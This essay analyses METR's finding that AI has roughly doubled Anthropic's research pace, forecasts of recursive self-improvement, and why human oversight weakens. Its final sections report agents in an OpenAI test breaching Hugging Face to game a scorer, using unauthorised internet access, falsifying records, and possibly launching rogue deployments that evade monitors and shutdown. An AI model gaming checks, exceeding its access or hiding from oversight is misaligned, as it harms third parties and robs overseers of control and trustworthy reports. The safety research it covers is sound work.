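An acceleration is a ratio, so it depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that Anthropic may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. If so, some of the company's recent speed-up reflects a return to its normal pace. Using a wider set of models makes the estimate depend less on one company's slow years.

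According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9x an overestimate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. In that case, their scores are a poor guide to what their models can do, and the estimate from Anthropic's models alone may be better.

Another, simpler cause may be that METR had Anthropic's newest internal models but probably not the equivalent from every rival. If other companies have also accelerated internally, a comparison that relies on their released models would miss it. Finding out would require a similar assessment at OpenAI or Google. For now, the 1.9x figure describes Anthropic and may not hold for the whole industry.

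### What caused the speed-up

Acceleration can be measured by comparing two observed rates of progress, but attributing it to AI requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure how much AI contributed. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

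The 80% is easy to misread. If it is AI's share of the acceleration, and the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, then AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the acceleration is only 1.3x, the same 80% means that AI speeds up progress by a little over a fifth.

Even perfect data would leave some of the credit ambiguous, because the effects of different causes multiply. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Suppose that new staff alone would have raised the pace to 1.25x, AI alone to 1.6x, and the two together to 2x. Removing AI would then eliminate 75% of the acceleration, and removing the new staff would eliminate 40%. These add up to 115% because part of the gain requires both and is counted twice. Someone could therefore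 honestly credit AI with 75% of the acceleration to emphasise its role, or with the 60% it would have achieved alone to play it down.

The old rate may also be the wrong baseline. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's assessment, explains why METR would find a large acceleration surprising. Research gets harder, and progress has relied on growing computing power, so a company would probably need a remarkable increase in something else to speed up. If progress would have slowed without AI, then AI is responsible for keeping up the old pace as well as exceeding it, and the 80% is too low.

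On the other hand, progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented that method without help from AI, so a steeper curve on its own is not evidence of RSI.

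METR's case that AI is the main cause therefore depends on how the work has changed inside Anthropic. Interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling due to AI. METR heard that most of the gain came from AI helping people, with only a few signs of AI making important contributions alone. But Brinsa writes that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. If the people doing the research disagree, the 80% is best treated as an informed guess.

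METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This would matter to the debate about compute bottlenecks, but METR says it isn't confident in its current view and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the details, so other researchers can't tell whether METR found evidence that the bottlenecks are weak or simply failed to find them.

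### Why a twelvefold gain for staff is weak evidence

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In October they answered informal Slack polls by reacting with an emoji, and their average estimate was that Anthropic's best internal model had multiplied their productivity by about 12. This was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain is different from a gain for the whole company.

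Suppose, though, that the twelvefold figure is right for the tasks where people use AI, and that those tasks used to take up 55% of working time. Out of every 100 hours, those 55 shrink to about 4.6. The other 45 stay the same, perhaps because they are spent waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next. The total is now 49.6 hours, so the company works about twice as fast.

If 55% of the work is sped up, as assumed above, raising the gain on that work from sixfold to twelvefold would make the company only about 9% faster. METR did not measure the 55%, which is the share that makes the two figures agree. Amdahl's law implies that the share matters more than the size of the gain. A twelvefold gain on 30% of the work gives an overall speed-up of 1.4x, and on 90% it gives 5.7x. The polls don't measure the share, so they are compatible with almost any of the speeds under discussion.

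There is also good reason to doubt the twelvefold figure itself. A randomised trial by METR in July 2025 showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract.

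The tools in that trial are long out of date, so it doesn't show how much AI helps now. But people probably haven't become much better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI, especially if they no longer do such tasks without it. METR (2026) similarly warned that the technical workers in its own survey struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately. METR had also criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its sample size, question wording and coarse answer options.

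METR (2026) tried to run a new trial, but more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find a comparison group. The developers who refuse may well be the ones who gain the most, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure the time developers spent on a task when they ran several AI agents at once. It still thought AI was probably speeding people up more than it had a year earlier.

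Outside estimates have been much lower than twelvefold. *My picture of the present in AI*, published before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of 2026. Models have improved a lot since then, so the two figures do not directly conflict. Still, a rise from 1.6x to 12x for engineers in about half a year is hard to believe when the company as a whole reached only 2x, unless the polls measure something much narrower.

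### Counting code

Records of what people produce avoid some of the problems with asking them how much faster they work. Anthropic reported in June that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues from this increase in a note that coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive, though he says that others at METR disagree (Kwa, 2026).

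His argument is stronger than it may first appear. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and half choosing ideas and interpreting results, and every project needs a fixed amount of both. If writing code became instant, she could spend the whole week on ideas and results. As a comment on Kwa's note points out, she would then finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. She would have no use for eight times as much.

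So if Anthropic's researchers really produce eight times as much useful code, they must be using it to replace some of their other work. One researcher gave METR an example of how this might happen. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI they try far more of them, which can partly replace thinking hard about whether each experiment is worth running.

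The claim that the code is "useful" rests on a weak assumption by Kwa that each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. AI systems can easily write long-winded code, and people may merge code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Anyone with access to Anthropic's code could check this by sampling code from both periods and comparing how much of each sample is still in use a few months later. Without such a check, the eightfold increase in code is stronger evidence that work at Anthropic has changed than of how much faster research has become.

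### Measuring how much of the work AI does

Claude led 26% of research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. The index rates how much of each kind of research work AI does. It can rise without research getting faster, because Claude may take over tasks that it does no faster than a person or that weren't holding up other work.

If the shares represent working time, the 26% can still be roughly compared with METR's doubling. Even if Claude finished the 26% instantly, the company would speed up by only about 1.35x, so the work that Claude leads can't alone explain a doubling. The overall speed-up would be about 2x if Claude did the 26% twelve times faster, sped up the roughly 64% on which it collaborates by 1.7x and left the remaining 10% unchanged. Most of the time saved would then come from work that people and Claude do together,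 which is also what Anthropic's researchers told METR.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude helped judge how much Claude does. The rise from under 1% to 26% could still be real, but a later Claude might apply the same scale differently from an earlier one. Human experts could check this by rating a sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings.

OpenAI measures itself against a milestone, the automated research intern it announced in *Research acceleration*. To qualify, a system has to handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged from its own measurements that it had reached this goal. That is compatible with Naam's 15-minute figure, which covers only unaided work, but neither result shows how much faster OpenAI is improving its models.

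The companies' figures therefore cannot be ranked against each other. A research manager at OpenAI could reasonably claim to be ahead on the length of tasks, and one at Anthropic on the share of work that AI leads, but neither would know which company was closer to a self-sustaining loop.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) proposes measures that companies and outside groups could track over time. One is the share of research spending that goes to computing power and other capital rather than people. If AI is replacing researchers, this share should rise, though it also rises when a company buys more chips for reasons unrelated to automation. Another is how researchers divide their time. If a team that used to write code all day now mostly reviews the work of agents, benchmarks would not detect the change. The paper also suggests recording incidents in which AI systems subvert the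 people in charge of them.

Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. An overall speed-up of 2x would be far less worrying if safety research were also going twice as fast. METR's assessment could have provided some evidence, because the original plan included checking how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

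### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the removed information. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and its findings did depend on material that Anthropic removed. METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

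Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its responsible scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

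This is a reasonable argument for keeping particular methods secret. If Anthropic has found a way to train models with much less computing power, publishing it would help every rival. The argument is weaker for summary figures, such as a range for how fast algorithms have improved, because a rival would learn little from them about how to make the same improvements. Since the two reasons favour secrecy in the same cases, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have published more if safety had been the only concern.

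The redactions make some of METR's claims harder to check than others. Outsiders can test whether a model's scores fit the steeper trend once Anthropic releases it, but they can't yet do this for Models 2, 3 and 4. They have even less evidence for checking the 80% attributed to AI and the absence of bottlenecks, which determine whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another competent group with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

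METR's independence is therefore important. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says that METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates. METR does rely on those companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

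METR still published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That is a good reason to trust METR's honesty, but METR could be mistaken. A mistake is more likely than dishonesty when a small team has eleven weeks to interpret evidence that the company's own researchers find confusing.

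McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. That may add useful detail, but the company would again decide what to include. A second outside group could provide a better check by reviewing the same records before seeing METR's conclusions, and Anthropic could allow this without publishing details it wants to keep from rivals.

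## How far ahead it can be foreseen

METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving in October 2026, but a company that wants to prepare for RSI needs to know what comes next. "Foreseeing" it could mean any of four things:

1. Predicting the date when AI starts to speed up research substantially.
2. Predicting how fast progress will go after that.
3. Predicting where progress will level off.
4. Raising an alarm early enough for people to act, even without knowing the other three.

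Succeeding at one of these doesn't mean succeeding at the others. METR managed a version of the fourth in May, when it pointed out in its review of Anthropic's February risk report that research could speed up a lot before AI had fully automated it. This looks right in hindsight. But one can know that a speedup is possible without knowing when it will happen or how large it will be, and thezvi notes that METR's own team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

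### Dating the onset

Many forecasts of the onset of recursive self-improvement start from METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR originally found that this horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated from newer data that recent doublings had taken about three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

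The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, used this trend to forecast dates. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He had also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that personal judgment alone brings the date forward by about half a year.

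In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers, and their dates moved only slightly.

After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, forecasts moved years earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

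A median that moves by about three years in three months gives a company little to plan with, even though it is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes. These dates also move for reasons other than new evidence. According to the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements to the model had changed the group's views more than new data had.

*AI 2027* slightly underestimated how much AI would speed up research and greatly overestimated how much AI could do alone. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speedup in progress from AI is now about five months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete with 80% success, and finds that the scenario's figure is 111 times too long.

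Earlier forecasts by other people gave later dates and varied much more. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The median date was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. A combined forecast from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

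The academics answered about three years before METR's assessment. Their answers also differed greatly depending on whether they were asked how likely a milestone was by a certain year or in which year it would reach a certain likelihood. A date for AGI is a poor guide to when RSI might begin, because AI could speed up AI research for many years before it could do most other jobs. Even if 2047 is right for AGI, a company could lose control of its research much earlier.

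### Predicting the speed

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot study on how fast AI might progress. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of prediction (METR, 2025). The main question was whether any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

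The study measured progress in "effective compute", which is the computing power the old methods would need to match a new model. If a developer uses twice the computing power and its new methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The median expert put the chance of the threefold acceleration at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%.

The organisers then asked the participants to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. When asked to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

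Even if the forecasters had known the speed, they would still have disagreed about the consequences. The median superforecaster gave each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, less than a 0.5% chance, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. METR warns that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that on several questions people disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the percentages deserve little weight. The study is better evidence that people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about its effects.

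Its main question is still open, because Anthropic's doubling is smaller than threefold, covers one year and uses a different measure. But the doubling exceeded several forecasts for 2026. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's finding as a 1.7x speed-up due to AI, and in August even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7x by November. *METR Time Horizons* had suggested that companies might reach about 2x in early 2028, and only if models could by then do tasks that take a person six months.

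These forecasts may not have been as wrong as they look. METR said a true acceleration of 1.3x would not surprise it. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is 1.24x, which is within Greenblatt's range.

OpenAI's figures also look closer to what he expected. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index. That is about 1.17 times Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year for the trend since late 2024, though this compares one company with a wider trend and includes every cause of progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that OpenAI published richer data than Anthropic allowed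 METR to publish, and reached a much more modest conclusion.

Even an accurate figure for today would leave next year's speed very uncertain. Suppose AI makes progress 1.7x as fast in November 2026 and made it 1.2x as fast in May. The extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold in six months. If it keeps growing at that rate, progress will be about 9.6x as fast by November 2027. But if the figure for May was really 1.4x, the same calculation gives only about 3.1x. Nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to distinguish 1.2x from 1.4x, so nobody can use this method to choose between the two forecasts.

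### Predicting where progress levels off

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then use a large share of computing power and be harder to scale up. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's computing power, the developer can increase it tenfold and use only 9% more in total. If it already uses half, a tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large.

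Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up instead. The mechanism in the argument could still be real, with only the date wrong, because developers may have found other improvements before the gains from this one ran out.

Limits on spending give a rougher date. The same post argues that after 2030, continuing to increase chip purchases at the current rate would cost trillions of dollars, so progress that depends on more chips would have to slow. On this view, AI either becomes good enough to transform research during the next few years of rapid spending or takes much longer. The argument doesn't predict how capable AI will be when the spending slows.

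In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a reason why progress could fade sooner, although she worries about the opposite. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that if better software has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, researchers must be finding software improvements about two to three times as fast, because computing power also contributes to progress. If experiments matter about as much as labour, finding improvements twice as fast takes four times the labour, and finding them three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Anthropic has also been using up easy ideas faster than before, so she guesses that its researchers now need an uplift of about 10x.

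If ideas run out faster at the higher speed, a constant 10x uplift would not maintain the doubling, and AI would have to contribute more and more to keep progress from slowing. Cotra thinks AI's contribution probably will keep growing, and that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. The disagreement is about returns to research, which nobody has measured well. METR's search for bottlenecks doesn't resolve it, because the search covered only the next 12 months.

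### Can smooth trends predict a sudden change?

Forecasts based on trends have a decent record. When Kokotajlo and colleagues updated their forecast in April, the newest models' time horizons were still following the fast trend that began in 2024. Even Naam, who thinks these charts are badly misleading, says the forecasters have in many cases been "stunningly accurate". Progress inside OpenAI also looks fairly gradual. The iXBT article says the company's agents succeeded on 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October. On tasks that take four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

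OpenAI also says it built its automated research intern by September, the target it had announced a year earlier. This is weaker evidence that people can foresee progress, because OpenAI set the target, worked towards it and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

The main problem is that these trends come from years when AI contributed little to AI research, so they mostly describe what people achieved with growing numbers of chips. A trend can fit every past model well and still fail to predict progress once AI does much of the research. Lifland and colleagues note that several of their own extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation.

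Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR said in May that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. If horizons double every four months, they will grow from 16 hours to 128 in a year, which is more than three working weeks. Measuring a horizon that long requires many tasks of that length and skilled people to do them for comparison. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

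The trend is in some doubt even below the ceiling. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter observed that the horizon for 80% success seemed to have returned to its older, slower growth after OpenAI's o3 model, while the 50% horizon kept climbing quickly. The two had previously moved together. Extrapolating them in early 2026 would have given different forecasts from the same models and tasks.

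Naam's comparison with real work suggests a much larger gap. He estimates from Epoch AI's index that the best model on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he matches the models more closely, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

Critics have objected that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. The second objection could matter a lot, because no model can reach 80% success on short tasks if more than a fifth of them are impossible. But it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, and it is no reason to believe the benchmark figure.

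Whether progress looks smooth or sudden also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where each degree adds the same amount of heat. Without such a scale, "twice as fast" reflects the choice of measure at least as much as the models. If time horizons double every four months, they take a year to go from one hour to eight, and also a year to go from one month to eight. These steps look equal on the chart, but for a company the first means less checking during the day, while the second could mean handing over entire research projects. So people who expect a smooth curve and people who expect a sudden change in how research works could both be right.

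### How much warning people would get

The table compares how much warning each view implies, counting from November 2026. The row based on Naam's figure assumes that OpenAI's 12 minutes doubles every four months. Naam thinks real-world progress has been much slower than the forecasts, so he would presumably expect a later date.

| Basis for the date | Milestone | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures model, restricted to runs that match METR's finding | Superhuman AI researcher, February 2027 | About 3 months |
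| AI Futures' straight-line extrapolation of research skill | Same, July to September 2027 | 8 to 10 months |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Same, late 2027 | About a year |
| Extrapolation of staff's self-reported gains | Same, mid-2028 | About a year and a half |
| OpenAI's target | Automated researcher under human supervision, March 2028 | 16 months |
| 12 minutes, doubling every four months | Month-long research tasks with 80% success, about the start of 2030 | A little over 3 years |
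| 2023 survey of AI academics, earlier of the two medians | AGI, 2047 | About 20 years |

The agreement among the first four rows is less impressive than it seems, because they all come from the same group and rely heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic, which redacted or produced much of it. The people who revised their forecasts in November also talk to one another. Cotra, for example, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. Her husband Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a world in which AI causes mass deaths or the overthrow of a government within six months. Mother Jones describes this as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that a plan should work whether or not one arrives that soon.

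In practice the warning would be shorter than the table implies, because people need time to notice that the pace has changed. Anthropic's old trend was about 13.6 points a year on its index, so a trend 1.9 times as fast would gain about one extra point a month. Claude Mythos Preview, a single unusually good model, scored 5.8 points above the old trend. A lasting 1.9x acceleration would take nearly six months to produce a gap that large, and a 1.3x acceleration would take about 17 months. Epoch AI had a similar problem with one of its four measures, which had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

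Outsiders find out even later because they can't see the newest models. The Indian Express reports that the first of the three internal models behind METR's finding finished training in July. By the time the AI Futures Project published its forecast in mid-August, part of what it considered very unlikely had probably already happened.

The public did get some earlier hints. thezvi points out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR's assessment. METR found that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. It published this view on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. If the AI Futures model is right about February 2027, a similar delay next time would be longer than the warning time that remains.

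## Why human control gets harder as AI does more of the research

A warning only helps if people can still change course when it arrives. The argument that recursive self-improvement makes this harder has four premises:

1. As AI does more of the research, people check a smaller share of it.
2. A flaw in one model can shape the model it helps to build.
3. Faster progress leaves less time between models, so people have less time to find the flaw.
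4. A capable model may behave differently during a test, so testing may miss the flaw.

If all four are true, a company could hand its research to a model with a serious flaw and find out only after that model had helped to build several others. The most worrying flaw is misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the misalignment of the one that built it and is also more capable. The report argues that the danger can begin as soon as companies rely on AI research they can't properly check, even without an intelligence explosion. The full cycle is still a hypothesis, and the report labels its diagram of it "illustrative".

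### How much people still check

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Nobody could read all their work, so the company uses other AI systems, called monitors, to look for harmful behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that the monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in every million transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues also infer that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions at OpenAI were passed on for further review.

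People depend almost entirely on the monitors to show them transcripts of rare but serious misbehaviour, because a small random sample is likely to catch only common problems. If reviewers picked their 50 transcripts a week at random and a model misbehaved in one of every hundred, they would see a case about every two weeks. If it misbehaved in one of every million, there would still be 50 to 100 cases a week, but the reviewers would find one only about every 380 years.

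In experiments by METR (2026), a monitor's ability to detect hidden side tasks depended on how strong it was relative to the agent it was watching. This is a problem for a company with a new model, which may be stronger than any monitor the company has good reason to trust.

People may also become worse at judging the work they do read. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers who do less of the work lose expertise and opportunities to notice problems. Pistillo and colleagues quote one company admitting that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

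For now, people make the biggest decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. But Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. As the automated work gets faster, each remaining human check accounts for more of the total delay, so the company has a growing incentive to remove it.

### How a flaw could pass from one model to the next

An AI system can affect its successor by choosing the successor's training data, scoring its attempts or writing its tests. Suppose a model tends to describe unfinished work as finished. If it also grades the next model, it may give high marks to answers that make the same false claim, and training will then make such claims more common, even if no one intends it. Pistillo and colleagues also worry about deliberate interference, in which a misaligned model alters training so that its successor shares its goals,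 or sabotages the tests that would reveal them.

Even a small risk of losing the intended behaviour in each generation adds up over many generations. Suppose each generation keeps the intended behaviour with probability 0.95, regardless of what happened to earlier generations. The probability that ten in a row keep it is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. At 0.99 per generation, it is about 0.90.

More frequent generations also raise the chance of a failure in any given year. If each generation has a 95% chance of avoiding failure, the chance of at least one failure in the first year is about 10% with two generations a year and about 46% with twelve, even though each model is equally reliable.

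The assumption of independence can make the outlook seem too bleak. If a training method worked on the last five models, that is some reason to expect it to work on the sixth. In the extreme case, a method works either on every model or on none. If the chance that it works is 95%, the chance that all ten generations keep the intended behaviour is also 95%, compared with 60% under independence.

The calculation also leaves out repairs. If a company catches and fixes four of every five failures before the flawed model does any research, only one in a hundred generations passes on a flaw, instead of one in twenty. The ten-generation figure then rises from 0.60 to 0.90, even if the original training doesn't improve. This is a good argument for keeping people involved even if they can't prevent most flaws.

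But the assumption can also hide risks. A method that worked on five weak models may fail on a much stronger one. If the probability of success starts at 0.99 and drops by one percentage point each generation, the chance that all ten generations succeed is only about 0.57.

The 0.95 may also be too high to begin with, because a company has to estimate it from checks that may fail together. Three independent checks that each miss a flaw 10% of the time will all miss it one time in a thousand, but if they share the same blind spot, all three will miss it one time in ten. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be a particular problem when AI does the safety research. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may make the same mistakes, and ten papers concluding that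 the next model is safe could all depend on one wrong assumption.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

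METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it give them passing scores on impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. The agents were wrong about what the scorer checked, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

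The incident is therefore weak evidence that models have secret long-term plans. It strongly suggests, though, that they can do serious harm without such plans, because developers train them to get high scores. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents had increasingly tried to cheat by probing the computer systems around them, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. So a flaw can grow during training, but the incident doesn't show whether the model would then pass it on to a successor.

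OpenAI's experience with its agents shows how slowly a company can notice a problem. An agent first left a message for other agents on a message board on 12 May. An internal team saw some of this activity, along with unauthorised internet access, in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, 69 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. If a company finishes a new model every month or two, a 69-day delay could be long enough for a flawed model to help build the next one.

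OpenAI was already using monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be a little optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Still, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Much of the failure therefore came from leaving out safeguards that OpenAI already had. This is better news than if nothing could have stopped the agents, though a company can make the same mistake again. (OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.)

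Some agents refused to take part. A few wrote that the activity was unethical, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. So the intended limits had survived in some agents while others ignored them. The calculation above leaves out this kind of mixed result, because in it a generation either keeps the intended behaviour or loses it.

The investigation also ran into the checking problem. METR had over a thousand extremely long transcripts, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of what they did. All the cases it saw were small, but people investigating an incident need to be able to trust such records.

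### Why models matter before their release

OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model behind most of the attack. The model still caused harm outside the company, so keeping a model private doesn't fully contain it. Even a model that stays inside the company can influence later models that are released, because the company may use it to write training code or evaluate those models.

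METR had studied this risk a few months before the incident. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. The podcast host Robert Wiblin calls the report the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them.

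METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) examines whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

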